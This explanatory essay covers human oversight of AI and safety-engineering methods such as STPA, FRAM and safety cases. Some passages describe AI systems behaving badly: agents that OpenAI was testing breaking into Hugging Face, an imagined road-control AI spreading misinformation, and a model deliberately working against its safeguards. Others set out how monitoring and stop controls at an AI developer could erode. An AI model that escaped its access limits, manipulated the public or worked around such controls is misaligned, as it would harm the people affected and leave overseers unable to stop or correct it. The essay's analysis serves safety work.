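To stop a wrong dose, the doctor needs information, time, competence, authority and a way to intervene. The screen has to show the child's weight, its unit and when it was measured. The doctor needs enough time to read this and enough knowledge of children's doses to recognise a wrong one. The hospital must let doctors reject drafts without justifying the delay to a manager. The software needs a button that stops the order before the pharmacy fills it. If any of these is missing, the others may be useless. For example,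 a doctor who has every relevant fact on the screen but only ten seconds per order will probably approve whatever appears.

Manheim and Homewood argue that regulations, including the EU AI Act with its oversight duty, don't make clear what kind of supervision they require. An organisation can then comply by adding a human supervisor whose judgement has no real effect. They want anyone who relies on human supervision to write down which failure the person should catch, what enables them to catch it and how the supervision could fail. These answers can change with how the system is used. For example, a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain loses that safeguard when it carries only children.

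### How people lose track of a machine

Even careful people can develop automation bias. If 98% of the assistant's drafts are correct, nearly every thorough check takes time and finds nothing, so the doctor's checks get shorter. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, explain that people trust a system more the longer it has performed well, and may end up ignoring their own experienced judgement. Some trust is sensible, because a doctor who recalculated every dose would gain little from the assistant. But that trust is based on the system's average record, which doesn't show whether this child's weight is in pounds.

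*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. People build it by doing a task. A doctor writing an order has to look up the patient's weight and may notice that 60 kilograms is odd for a six-year-old, but a doctor reading a finished draft can skip that step. When something goes wrong, a supervisor who has only been watching must first work out what state the system is in, often under pressure. Tsamados and colleagues connect this problem with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France's Rio–Paris flight 447, in which the operators could neither find the cause of the failure nor manage without the failed system. After American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly forces, the US Army admitted that the batteries' operators commonly lost track of the aircraft on their screens.

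Operators' skills fade from lack of practice. The three problems reinforce one another. Operators who practise less become less sensitive to warning signs, so they rely on the machine more and practise even less. Tsamados and colleagues add that organisations may respond to poor human intervention by automating more of the work, which makes the next intervention harder.

### A reviewer who adds errors

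Even an attentive reviewer can add more errors than they remove. Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 orders, of which 20 are wrong. The doctor corrects half of the errors but also introduces errors into 5% of the 980 correct drafts. Patients now face 59 wrong orders (the 10 that the doctor missed plus 49 new ones) instead of 20.

If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, review reduces the number of errors only when

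c × e > f × (1 − e)

| Wrong drafts in 1,000 | Catch rate | False-change rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| 20 | 100% | 5% | 20 | 49 | 49 |
| 20 | 50% | 1% | 10 | about 10 | about 20 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.5% | 10 | about 5 | about 15 |
| 200 | 50% | 5% | 100 | 40 | 140 |

Even a perfect catch rate would leave this doctor with 49 errors, so improving the catch rate alone is not enough. The false-change rate has to fall below about 1%, or 10 of the 980 correct drafts. Training that only urges doctors to be more suspicious could therefore backfire by raising both rates.

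In the last row, the same doctor improves the results of a much worse assistant. With these two rates, review reduces errors as long as the assistant gets more than about 9% of drafts wrong. If a hospital installs a better model but keeps the same doctors and approval step, review could start to add more errors than it removes.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they aren't. This doctor would still do more good than harm if the errors they caught were on average more than 4.9 times as harmful as the ones they introduced. That could easily be true if the doctor catches tenfold overdoses and the errors they introduce are slightly unsuitable dose times. A hospital should therefore count errors by severity before deciding whether to keep the review.

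### People and AI in experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of the research, fits this arithmetic. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

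People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The pair did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54), but better than either alone when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. In identifying birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems they covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the doctor does.

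The experiments varied greatly, and many used students or paid online workers. The AI systems tested are also several years old. With more capable models, the AI would more often be the stronger partner, which is the situation where people worsened the result most. But average accuracy may understate what a human overseer contributes, because it counts preventing a disaster the same as preventing a minor mistake.

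More recent evidence from medicine is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials of doctors working with AI. The largest trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two people. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, a sign of missed cases, were no more common.

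This trial shows that AI can help readers, but not what the readers added to the AI, because no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. A much smaller trial of GPT-4, by now an old model, also tested the AI alone. Fifty doctors worked through complex written cases, scoring 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained very little from access to a model that scored higher than they did, at least on written cases.

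Other experiments looked at what happens when the AI is wrong. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can follow bad advice, but its figures don't predict the error rate in a clinic, because real products are wrong far less often and no patient's care depended on the answers.

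An AI can also mislead people when it fails to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean that there was no cancer.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In one trial, researchers gave 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI access to a language model's suggestions. For half the doctors, the suggestions contained serious errors in three of six cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the other half. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came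 from an AI or from a human expert.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

The most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. Afterwards the tool was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The study compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after.

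The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% between the two periods. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that doctors mainly missed less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas were too rare to be sure.

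The comparison between the two periods was not randomized, so something else may have changed over those months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a *polyp* (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 millimetres across.

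| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant gain was among the less experienced doctors while they used the tool. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in their skill.

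The two studies may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues measured skill after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A loss that appears during regular use and fades once the tool is removed would explain both results. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal", but doctors may improve through ordinary experience over three years, which could hide a loss.

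For a hospital, the Polish situation is the more worrying one. If the prescribing assistant fails, doctors who relied on it that morning must write the orders themselves that afternoon. Their skill might return after months without the assistant, but that would be too late for those orders.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was watching a television show on her phone. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had not identified her as a pedestrian, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). An attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

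The US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also cited Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of operators, and lack of adequate means to counter their complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The board's chairman called the crash "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

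Some of Uber's decisions left the operator with more to do and less support. FenderBender's *Uber Driver Found Responsible for Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that Uber had disabled emergency braking and had not equipped its software to recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks. So when the software misread what was ahead, the company relied on one person's attention, which wears down over long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

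The operator had the authority to stop the car and could have used the brake pedal to do so. She was distracted throughout the trip, and nothing Uber had in place corrected that. A second person in the car, or a camera that sounded an alarm when her eyes left the road, might have corrected it within minutes.

There was also little outside pressure on Uber to fix this. The NTSB criticised Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing and told the American road safety regulator that tests on public roads needed safety risk management requirements. FenderBender's headline holds only the driver responsible. The crash is a single case, but it shows why an inquiry limited to the operator's mistake would leave the next operator in the same position.

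### When a human check excuses a bad system

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human oversight can protect the system more than the public. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 policies and found that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty or contested algorithms without fixing their problems.

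Suppose a welfare office wants to use software that flags people for fraud investigations, and critics point out that it often accuses innocent people. The office promises that an official will review every case. This meets the requirement for human oversight and quiets the critics, so the office starts using the software without fixing it. If the official then approves a false accusation, the office and the supplier can both blame the official, who may have had only a few minutes to question a score that nobody could explain. According to a university news item (Hindi, 2025, *Green*), Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases to review and are "on a tight schedule".

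Doctors face a similar risk of blame. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong AI recommendation and for rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. This puts the burden on the institution that chooses the system, and Uber's case suggests that it belongs there.

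The experiments support the first part of his argument in many settings, but the bird photographs are an exception. His second claim is harder to test. Researchers would have to find agencies that adopted a flawed algorithm only because an oversight rule made it acceptable. Without the rule, some agencies might have used the same algorithm with no human check, which could be worse.

### Making the reviewer's job possible

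Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these failures come from badly designed jobs. Their best evidence is the Swedish screening trial, in which readers found more cancers with much less work. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when it points to a specific place that a person can quickly check, and that a suggested diagnosis is harder to use because checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided. No trial in his review tested this directly.

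Alerts can work when they concern one urgent finding and reach people who can act on it. In a trial at four stroke centres, software detected blocked arteries on scans and alerted the team by group message. Patients received treatment to remove the clot about 11 minutes sooner. The sepsis models gave staff dozens of alerts for each patient who would soon fall ill, and people quickly learn to dismiss such warnings.

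Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Participants typically did about 30 trials in one session and never learned the correct answers. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback.

Feedback made the most difference in studies where the AI also explained its answers. With explanations alone, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30) but too uncertain to rule out zero. An explanation may make bad advice more persuasive until people have seen how often such explanations mislead. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the difference could have another cause. Feedback is harder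 to provide in a hospital, where a doctor may never hear what happened to the patient.

Having a second person decide on the doctor's changes could help too. In the example with 1,000 drafts, the doctor wanted to change 59, of which 10 were wrong and 49 were right. If the doctor had to send those 59 to a pharmacist instead of changing them alone, and the pharmacist judged them all correctly, only the 10 errors the doctor missed would remain. Even if the pharmacist misjudged one in ten, about 16 errors would remain, fewer than the original 20. This works because the pharmacist sees a short list on which about one draft in six is wrong, and can spend far more time on each draft than the doctor could when reviewing 1,000.

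These figures are invented, but a hospital could measure its own. It could slip drafts with known errors into the doctors' queue, block those drafts from reaching the pharmacy, and count how many errors the doctors caught. A pharmacist would have to review a sample of the doctors' edits to count harmful changes to correct drafts. The planted errors would have to be rare, because doctors who see a mistake in every fifth draft will check more carefully than usual. With only 20 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 50% could reflect a true rate between about 30% and 70%, so the hospital would need more of them and would have to spread the test over months. Telling each doctor immediately which errors they had missed would also give them the feedback that most of the experiments left out.

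## What do safety engineering methods find that model testing misses?

A test of the hospital's prescribing assistant can measure how often the model drafts a wrong dose. It can't reveal that the manager with the power to switch the assistant off never hears about the errors, or that the AI company will replace the model before the hospital has tested the new version. Safety engineers have methods for finding such hazards before anyone is harmed. Studies applying these methods to AI have found specific, plausible hazards outside the model, but they don't measure whether using the methods prevents accidents.

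System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a widely used method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of MIT set out in a 2018 handbook. It uses Leveson's idea of a control structure, in which instructions pass down from one controller to the next and feedback passes up.

### Losses and hazards

An STPA starts with *losses*, the outcomes that the people involved want to avoid. For the prescribing assistant, these could be a patient's death or injury, delayed treatment and the exposure of private records. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI and suggests listing about four to six losses. It includes losses that traditional safety work would often leave out, such as damage to a doctor's reputation.

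The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. "The assistant drafts a wrong dose" is a poor choice, because a doctor may discard the draft and nobody is harmed. Two better ones are:

- H1: the pharmacy holds an approved order with a dose that is unsafe for the patient.
- H2: a patient who urgently needs a drug has no valid order.

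Reversing a hazard gives a rule for the whole system. For H1, the rule is that the pharmacy must never hold an unsafe order. If that rule fails, a backup rule requires someone to find the order and stop it before a nurse gives the drug. Listing H2 as well keeps the hospital from reducing H1 by blocking every doubtful order, which would make H2 worse.

### Who controls whom

Next, the analysts draw the control structure. The AI company decides which version of the model runs. The hospital's software team sets the assistant's instructions and permissions, and a manager decides which wards may use it. The doctor approves or rejects each draft, and the pharmacist decides whether to release the drug. For each decision, the analysts ask what feedback the decision-maker gets. They might discover that pharmacists correct wrong doses by phoning the doctor, so neither the manager nor the AI company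 learns of the errors.

The assistant's place in the diagram depends on the hospital's rules. Rismani and colleagues found this with a model that a Dutch hospital was developing to predict sepsis in premature babies. The model's alarm is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the alarm becomes an instruction and the model moves above the doctor in the diagram. The model would get the same test score under either policy. Similarly, a hospital that makes doctors justify every rejected draft gives the prescribing assistant some control over them.

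### Four ways an action can be unsafe

The analysts then ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. They consider what happens if nobody takes the action, if someone takes it when it is unsafe, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it stops too soon or goes on too long.

| Control action | Not given | Given when unsafe | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or held too long |
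|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves a draft | A child in urgent need has no order (H2) | The dose is ten times too high (H1) | The doctor approves before a nurse has weighed the child (H1) | Does not apply, since approval is a single act |
| Manager suspends the assistant | It keeps drafting after two similar overdoses (H1) | Too few doctors are on duty to write orders unaided (H2) | The suspension waits for a weekly meeting (H1) | The manager restores the assistant before anyone has found the fault (H1) |
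| AI company replaces the model, running both versions during the change | A known dosing fault stays in use (H1) | The new version misreads the hospital's weight records (H1) | The change comes before the hospital's own test (H1) | The company withdraws the old version while the hospital still needs it (H2) |

A complete entry names the controller, what goes wrong, the action, the circumstances and the hazard. An example is "The manager does not suspend the assistant after two similar overdoses in a week, which leaves unsafe orders at the pharmacy (H1)." The circumstances matter because they can determine whether an action is right or wrong. Suspending the assistant protects patients after two overdoses, but it could delay treatment on a night when the ward is short of doctors.

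Testing the model could reveal the misread weight records but none of the manager's unsafe actions, because the manager is not part of the test.

### From causes to requirements

The last step is to ask why each unsafe action might happen and turn each possible cause into a requirement. The manager may lack feedback or misunderstand it, follow a bad rule, or have a competing aim. The manager may also give the right instruction, but no one carries it out.

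| Why the assistant might keep running after two overdoses | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pharmacists correct doses by phone, so the manager never hears of them | The ordering software logs each correction and alerts the manager to the second similar one |
| The manager sees the log but takes the errors for doctors' typing mistakes | The log shows the assistant's draft beside the final order |
| Only a committee can suspend the assistant | The manager on duty can suspend it alone, and the committee reviews the decision later |
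| The manager fears that the ward could not cope without it | The rota keeps enough staff to write and check orders by hand |
| The manager suspends it, but one ward's computers keep running it | The software confirms for each ward that the assistant is off |

The hospital can analyse its supplier, the AI company, in the same way. The company might change the model too early because it doesn't know that anyone uses the model to calculate children's doses, or because it sent the notice to someone who has left the hospital. The hospital cannot give the company orders, so it would have to put requirements to prevent this in the contract.

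Every requirement can be traced back to a hazard, so if the hospital later wants to save money by dropping the log of corrections, it can look up why the log exists. Some requirements also involve model testing. If the analysts suspect that the assistant confuses pounds with kilograms, the hospital should test it on records that contain both. STPA helps testers choose better tests, but it doesn't replace testing because it can't show how often the model makes that mistake.

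Rismani and colleagues took the analysis as far as the causes for three AI systems: the Dutch sepsis alarm, a program under development in Canada that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found 12 unsafe actions in the use of the sepsis alarm on the ward, including a doctor ordering a blood test too late and the model raising so many alarms that doctors stop responding. They point out that even if the model passed an audit of its accuracy, a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstood an alarm.

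One hazard on their list resembles the fault that the Michigan team described in Epic's sepsis model. The training data might contain information that exists only because a doctor already suspects sepsis, so the model would learn to detect the doctor's suspicion. The hazard is realistic, but listing it doesn't prove that STPA can predict faults, because the Michigan study had come out three years earlier. The Dutch alarm was also running without doctors using it, so nobody could check whether the hazards on the ward would occur.

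### Accidents without a clear mistake

Analysts use STPA to find unsafe actions, but an accident can also happen when everyone's work stays within its normal range. With the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed, they can trace how ordinary variations in several tasks can combine to cause an accident.

The analysts first divide the work into functions, such as "approve a draft order", and describe up to six aspects of each. For the doctor's approval, the input is the draft and the output is an approved order. A precondition is that the doctor has examined the child. The resources include the doctor's time, the controls include the hospital's prescribing rules, and the time limit is the next drug round. The analysts then link functions wherever one's output affects another, and ask what happens if several vary at once.

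Suppose the hospital lets nurses estimate a child's weight in an emergency and weigh the child later. On a busy day, a nurse estimates 20 kilograms and doesn't weigh the child until the afternoon. The assistant uses the estimate to draft a dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram, or 200 milligrams. The doctor is also busy and checks the draft quickly. The pharmacist checks the dose against the recorded weight, and they match. But the child weighs 14 kilograms and should get 140 milligrams, so the dose is 43% too high.

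Nobody has broken a rule. The model has done its arithmetic correctly, so a test of the model would count the draft as correct. The checks fail together because they all use the same estimated weight, and because a busy day makes the nurse late and the doctor hurried. The hospital could prevent the error by clearly marking estimated weights and requiring a measured weight before the second dose.

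FRAM should describe how people actually work, which often differs from the written procedure, so analysts need to watch the ward or study its records. If they read only the hospital's policy, they might assume that nurses weigh every child within minutes.

### Three methods applied to an AI developer

The same methods can be used on a company that trains models. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a typical AI developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They based this generic company on laws, research and real developers' published documents, and assumed it had reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring, limits on the agent's access and human review of its code.

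In Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts treat a written plan as a control structure and look for missing parts. Applying STECA to the published rules revealed about 50 points on which the rules were incomplete or inconsistent. The documents described technical barriers in some detail but didn't name anyone responsible for keeping access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting the AI, or reporting incidents. One named controller could allow wider use of a model before an audit, but no named controller could narrow its use.

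Carlucci and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot verify whether real companies have people in these roles, not that the roles are empty. Some of the gaps may have narrowed since, at least at OpenAI, which by November had described how its staff should respond to serious alerts.

The STPA covered the developer's safety team, its engineers and the AI agent. One unsafe action was a late order to stop the agent. The order might be late because the safety team has to go through a slow approval procedure, or because the warning is waiting in a queue. Both can happen even when every person and program works as intended.

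OpenAI's targets for its most serious alerts allow up to an hour between spotting a concern and stopping the work. An agent that took one action every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour, even if the stop instruction worked immediately once sent. That rate is an assumption, and a real analysis would use the company's logs.

With FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues found four ways in which good safeguards could gradually stop working:

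- Staff make small, sensible changes, such as granting an exception or removing a monitoring rule that has never caught anything. The same pressure to work faster lies behind all these changes, so several safeguards weaken together.
- The company installs a new model, but its monitors are still adjusted to the old one.
- The agent's code and tests become a growing part of the standard by which people and programs judge its later work, so its habitual errors start to look normal.
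- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up checking whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

The last of these could happen in the hospital too, if the assistant gave a fluent reason for each dose.

Carlucci and colleagues had no internal data to show that any of these possibilities occurs. This seriously limits the FRAM analysis, since the method needs observations of real work. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which could have influenced what they considered. A method that never rejects a hazard would be of little use, so it is a good sign that they discarded two early FRAM patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem.

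FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is a poor fit for a model that deliberately works against its safeguards. Developers would still need to look for that behavior by testing and inspecting the model itself.

If safeguards do erode in this way, a published safety framework won't show it, because daily practice can change while the text stays the same. Carlucci and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring companies to regularly report figures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Companies would publish totals and give the sensitive details only to an auditor. These figures would be more useful than another policy document because a regulator could see a safeguard weakening before it failed.

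### Forecasts about imagined systems

Some researchers have applied related methods to AI systems that don't exist yet. In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined MILTON, an artificial general intelligence that would run the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. It would control self-driving cars, road signs and surveillance systems, and a team of people would monitor it.

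The researchers used Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which describes a system as three networks: its tasks, the people and machines that carry them out, and the information they use. The first network had five main tasks, the second had 33 people, organisations and technologies, and the third had 41 pieces of information. The researchers then broke the links between tasks, and between MILTON and the others in the second network, by supposing that a piece of information didn't get through. In the hospital, this would mean asking what happens if the child's weight or allergies never reach the assistant.

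The analysis identified 363 risks. McLean and colleagues could put one risk in several categories, and the table leaves out some categories, so the columns don't add up to the totals.

| What the risk affects | Broken links between tasks | Broken links between MILTON and others |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 |
| Human control over MILTON | 11 | 10 |
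| Environment | 7 | 14 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 |
| Total number of risks | 141 | 222 |

The number 363 is a poor measure of how dangerous MILTON would be. If the team had divided "road conditions" into ice, fog and flooding, it would have found more risks in the same imagined system. The figures also contain no probabilities, and they count a minor delay as much as a fatal crash.

The researchers found that public relations was one of MILTON's most important tasks, although they had not made it a stated goal. MILTON would have no direct link to cyclists and pedestrians, so it would have to influence them through apps and social media. McLean and colleagues worry that it could use misinformation to do so. A planner could deal with that risk early by deciding what such a system may tell the public and who checks it.

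Salmon, Baber and colleagues used the same broken-links method and a related one on their imagined combat aircraft commanded by artificial general intelligence. They sorted the risks into five categories: poor performance, badly aligned goals, superintelligence, excessive control, and *enfeeblement*, in which people become less capable by relying on the machine. They concluded that existing defence procedures could manage most of the performance risks. They called for new controls on the remaining risks, including those from goals and superintelligence, which conventional safety management had never dealt with.

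Both studies are forecasts, and nobody can compare them with accident records until such systems exist. No one outside the road study's research team validated its networks or its list of risks. McLean and colleagues reply that no outside experts exist on a system nobody is building. But researchers could test the method on an existing system, such as a city's traffic-light software, and see whether the risks they list match the faults that later occur.

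### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. A list of hazards doesn't show this. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains how to build a safety case from an STPA.

The hospital's main claim might be that the assistant is safe enough to draft orders for one children's ward while a pharmacist checks every order. To support this, the hospital would argue that it has prevented each loss on its list. For each loss, it would show that it prevents the hazards that could lead to the loss, and that its control actions prevent each hazard. It would then list the ways each control action could be unsafe and their causes, and give evidence that it has dealt with every cause.

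One small part of the argument could run like this:

1. No child on the ward receives a harmful dose from an order drafted by the assistant.
2. This requires that no unsafe order remains at the pharmacy (H1).
3. Suspending the assistant after repeated errors helps to prevent H1, but only if the manager hears of the errors in time.
4. In 20 unannounced drills, the ordering software alerted the manager within five minutes every time.

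The model's test results would appear at the same level as the drills, as evidence about one set of causes. An excellent score could not make up for a missing alert to the manager. The drills have limits too, because an alert that fails one time in 20 would still have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of working 20 times in a row.

A safety case can be well argued and still wrong if it overlooks a hazard. Mylius tested whether STPA could help find such omissions by applying it to a scenario in which an AI company uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this scenario, and STPA identified causes of hazards that the sketch had not addressed. For instance, security staff might lack the authority to stop a project when research managers object, or nobody might check that an automatic safety step had worked.

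These are useful additions, but the comparison is tilted towards STPA because the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes, and he worked through only four unsafe actions, all linked to a single hazard out of 18. His analysis is better evidence for using a systematic procedure than for choosing STPA in particular. Such a procedure could still improve on current practice, since Mylius reports that developers' safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic way of identifying hazards.

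Another weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the project to go ahead. The Nimrod Review, the official report on the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan, drew lessons about how safety cases should work. Mylius takes from it that hazard analysis should lead to action. It would help to have a reader who is free to reject the case, such as a regulator or an independent board. Mylius also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance.

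A developer could write its safety case before it releases a model or before it trains one. A case written at release can include the model's test results. Before training, the model doesn't exist, so the evidence would have to come from smaller models, forecasts and the controls around the training run, such as who can stop it. This evidence is less informative about the model, but it comes early enough to change the plan. An early case can also cover harm during training and internal testing. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so a case written only for release would have come too late. It is sensible to write a first version before training and revise it as test results come in.

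### Evidence from aviation and other industries

Supporters of STPA can point to its use in industries with much more safety experience than AI has. *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, includes guidance on it. The engineering body SAE has published a standard for it, J3307. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), though with a notice that it is not FAA policy. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he isn't a neutral judge. But *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describes an FAA-sponsored review that also involved specialists from European and Brazilian regulators, NASA and ICAO.

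This interest suggests that experienced safety engineers consider STPA worth their time, but it doesn't show how many accidents the method has prevented. Aviation has adopted many other safety measures over the same period. Aircraft also change much more slowly than AI models, so an analysis of an aircraft stays valid for longer.

A pilot project at Google comes closer to measuring results. Two engineers spent five months, part-time, using STPA to look for weaknesses in one of the company's services. Mylius reports that they found defects, and that knowing about them earlier would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. Because those incidents actually happened, this is better evidence than a list of imagined hazards. But the engineers judged in hindsight what could have been prevented, and the project was about keeping a service running, not about harm from AI.

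The Google project is also evidence against the complaint that STPA takes too long for a fast-moving company. Mylius adds that analysts can start with the losses that matter most and reuse much of the work for the next product. The hospital, for example, could begin with overdoses in children and leave lost staff time until later. But it would still need to draw a full control structure and update it whenever the model, the staffing or the rules changed.

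Skilled people can also use the method badly. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project in which a talented team had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without getting the expected results. The auditors used a worksheet based on the SAE standard to help them decide whether the project should continue, change direction or pause. A hospital or developer that claims to have "done an STPA" should therefore be able to show the work to someone who can check it.

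### How much depends on the analyst

Two competent teams can examine the same hospital and list different hazards, because each team has to decide which losses matter, where the system ends and who counts as a controller. For example, a team that leaves the AI company out of its diagram will not find hazards in the company's updates. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably have found different hazards, but they argue that the method at least makes each judgement visible, so that others can challenge it.

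Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, and comparing their results. The overlap between two lists can even give a rough estimate of what both teams missed. If one team finds *a* hazards, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ (a × b) ÷ m

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are the same. The estimated total is 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten are probably still missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will notice the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The real number of missing hazards could therefore be well above ten.

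Rismani and colleagues note that STPA also misses how colleagues persuade one another or make decisions together, because it describes every relationship as control and feedback. A junior doctor may approve a doubtful draft because a respected consultant likes the assistant, and no arrow in the diagram would show this. It is also unclear how far the method extends to more advanced AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used it in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* to develop a list of prompts for finding ways that people could lose control of an AI system. They examined only a simple arrangement and did not fully address groups of AI agents or systems that change their own training. They call it an open question whether their approach would work for artificial general intelligence or anything beyond it.

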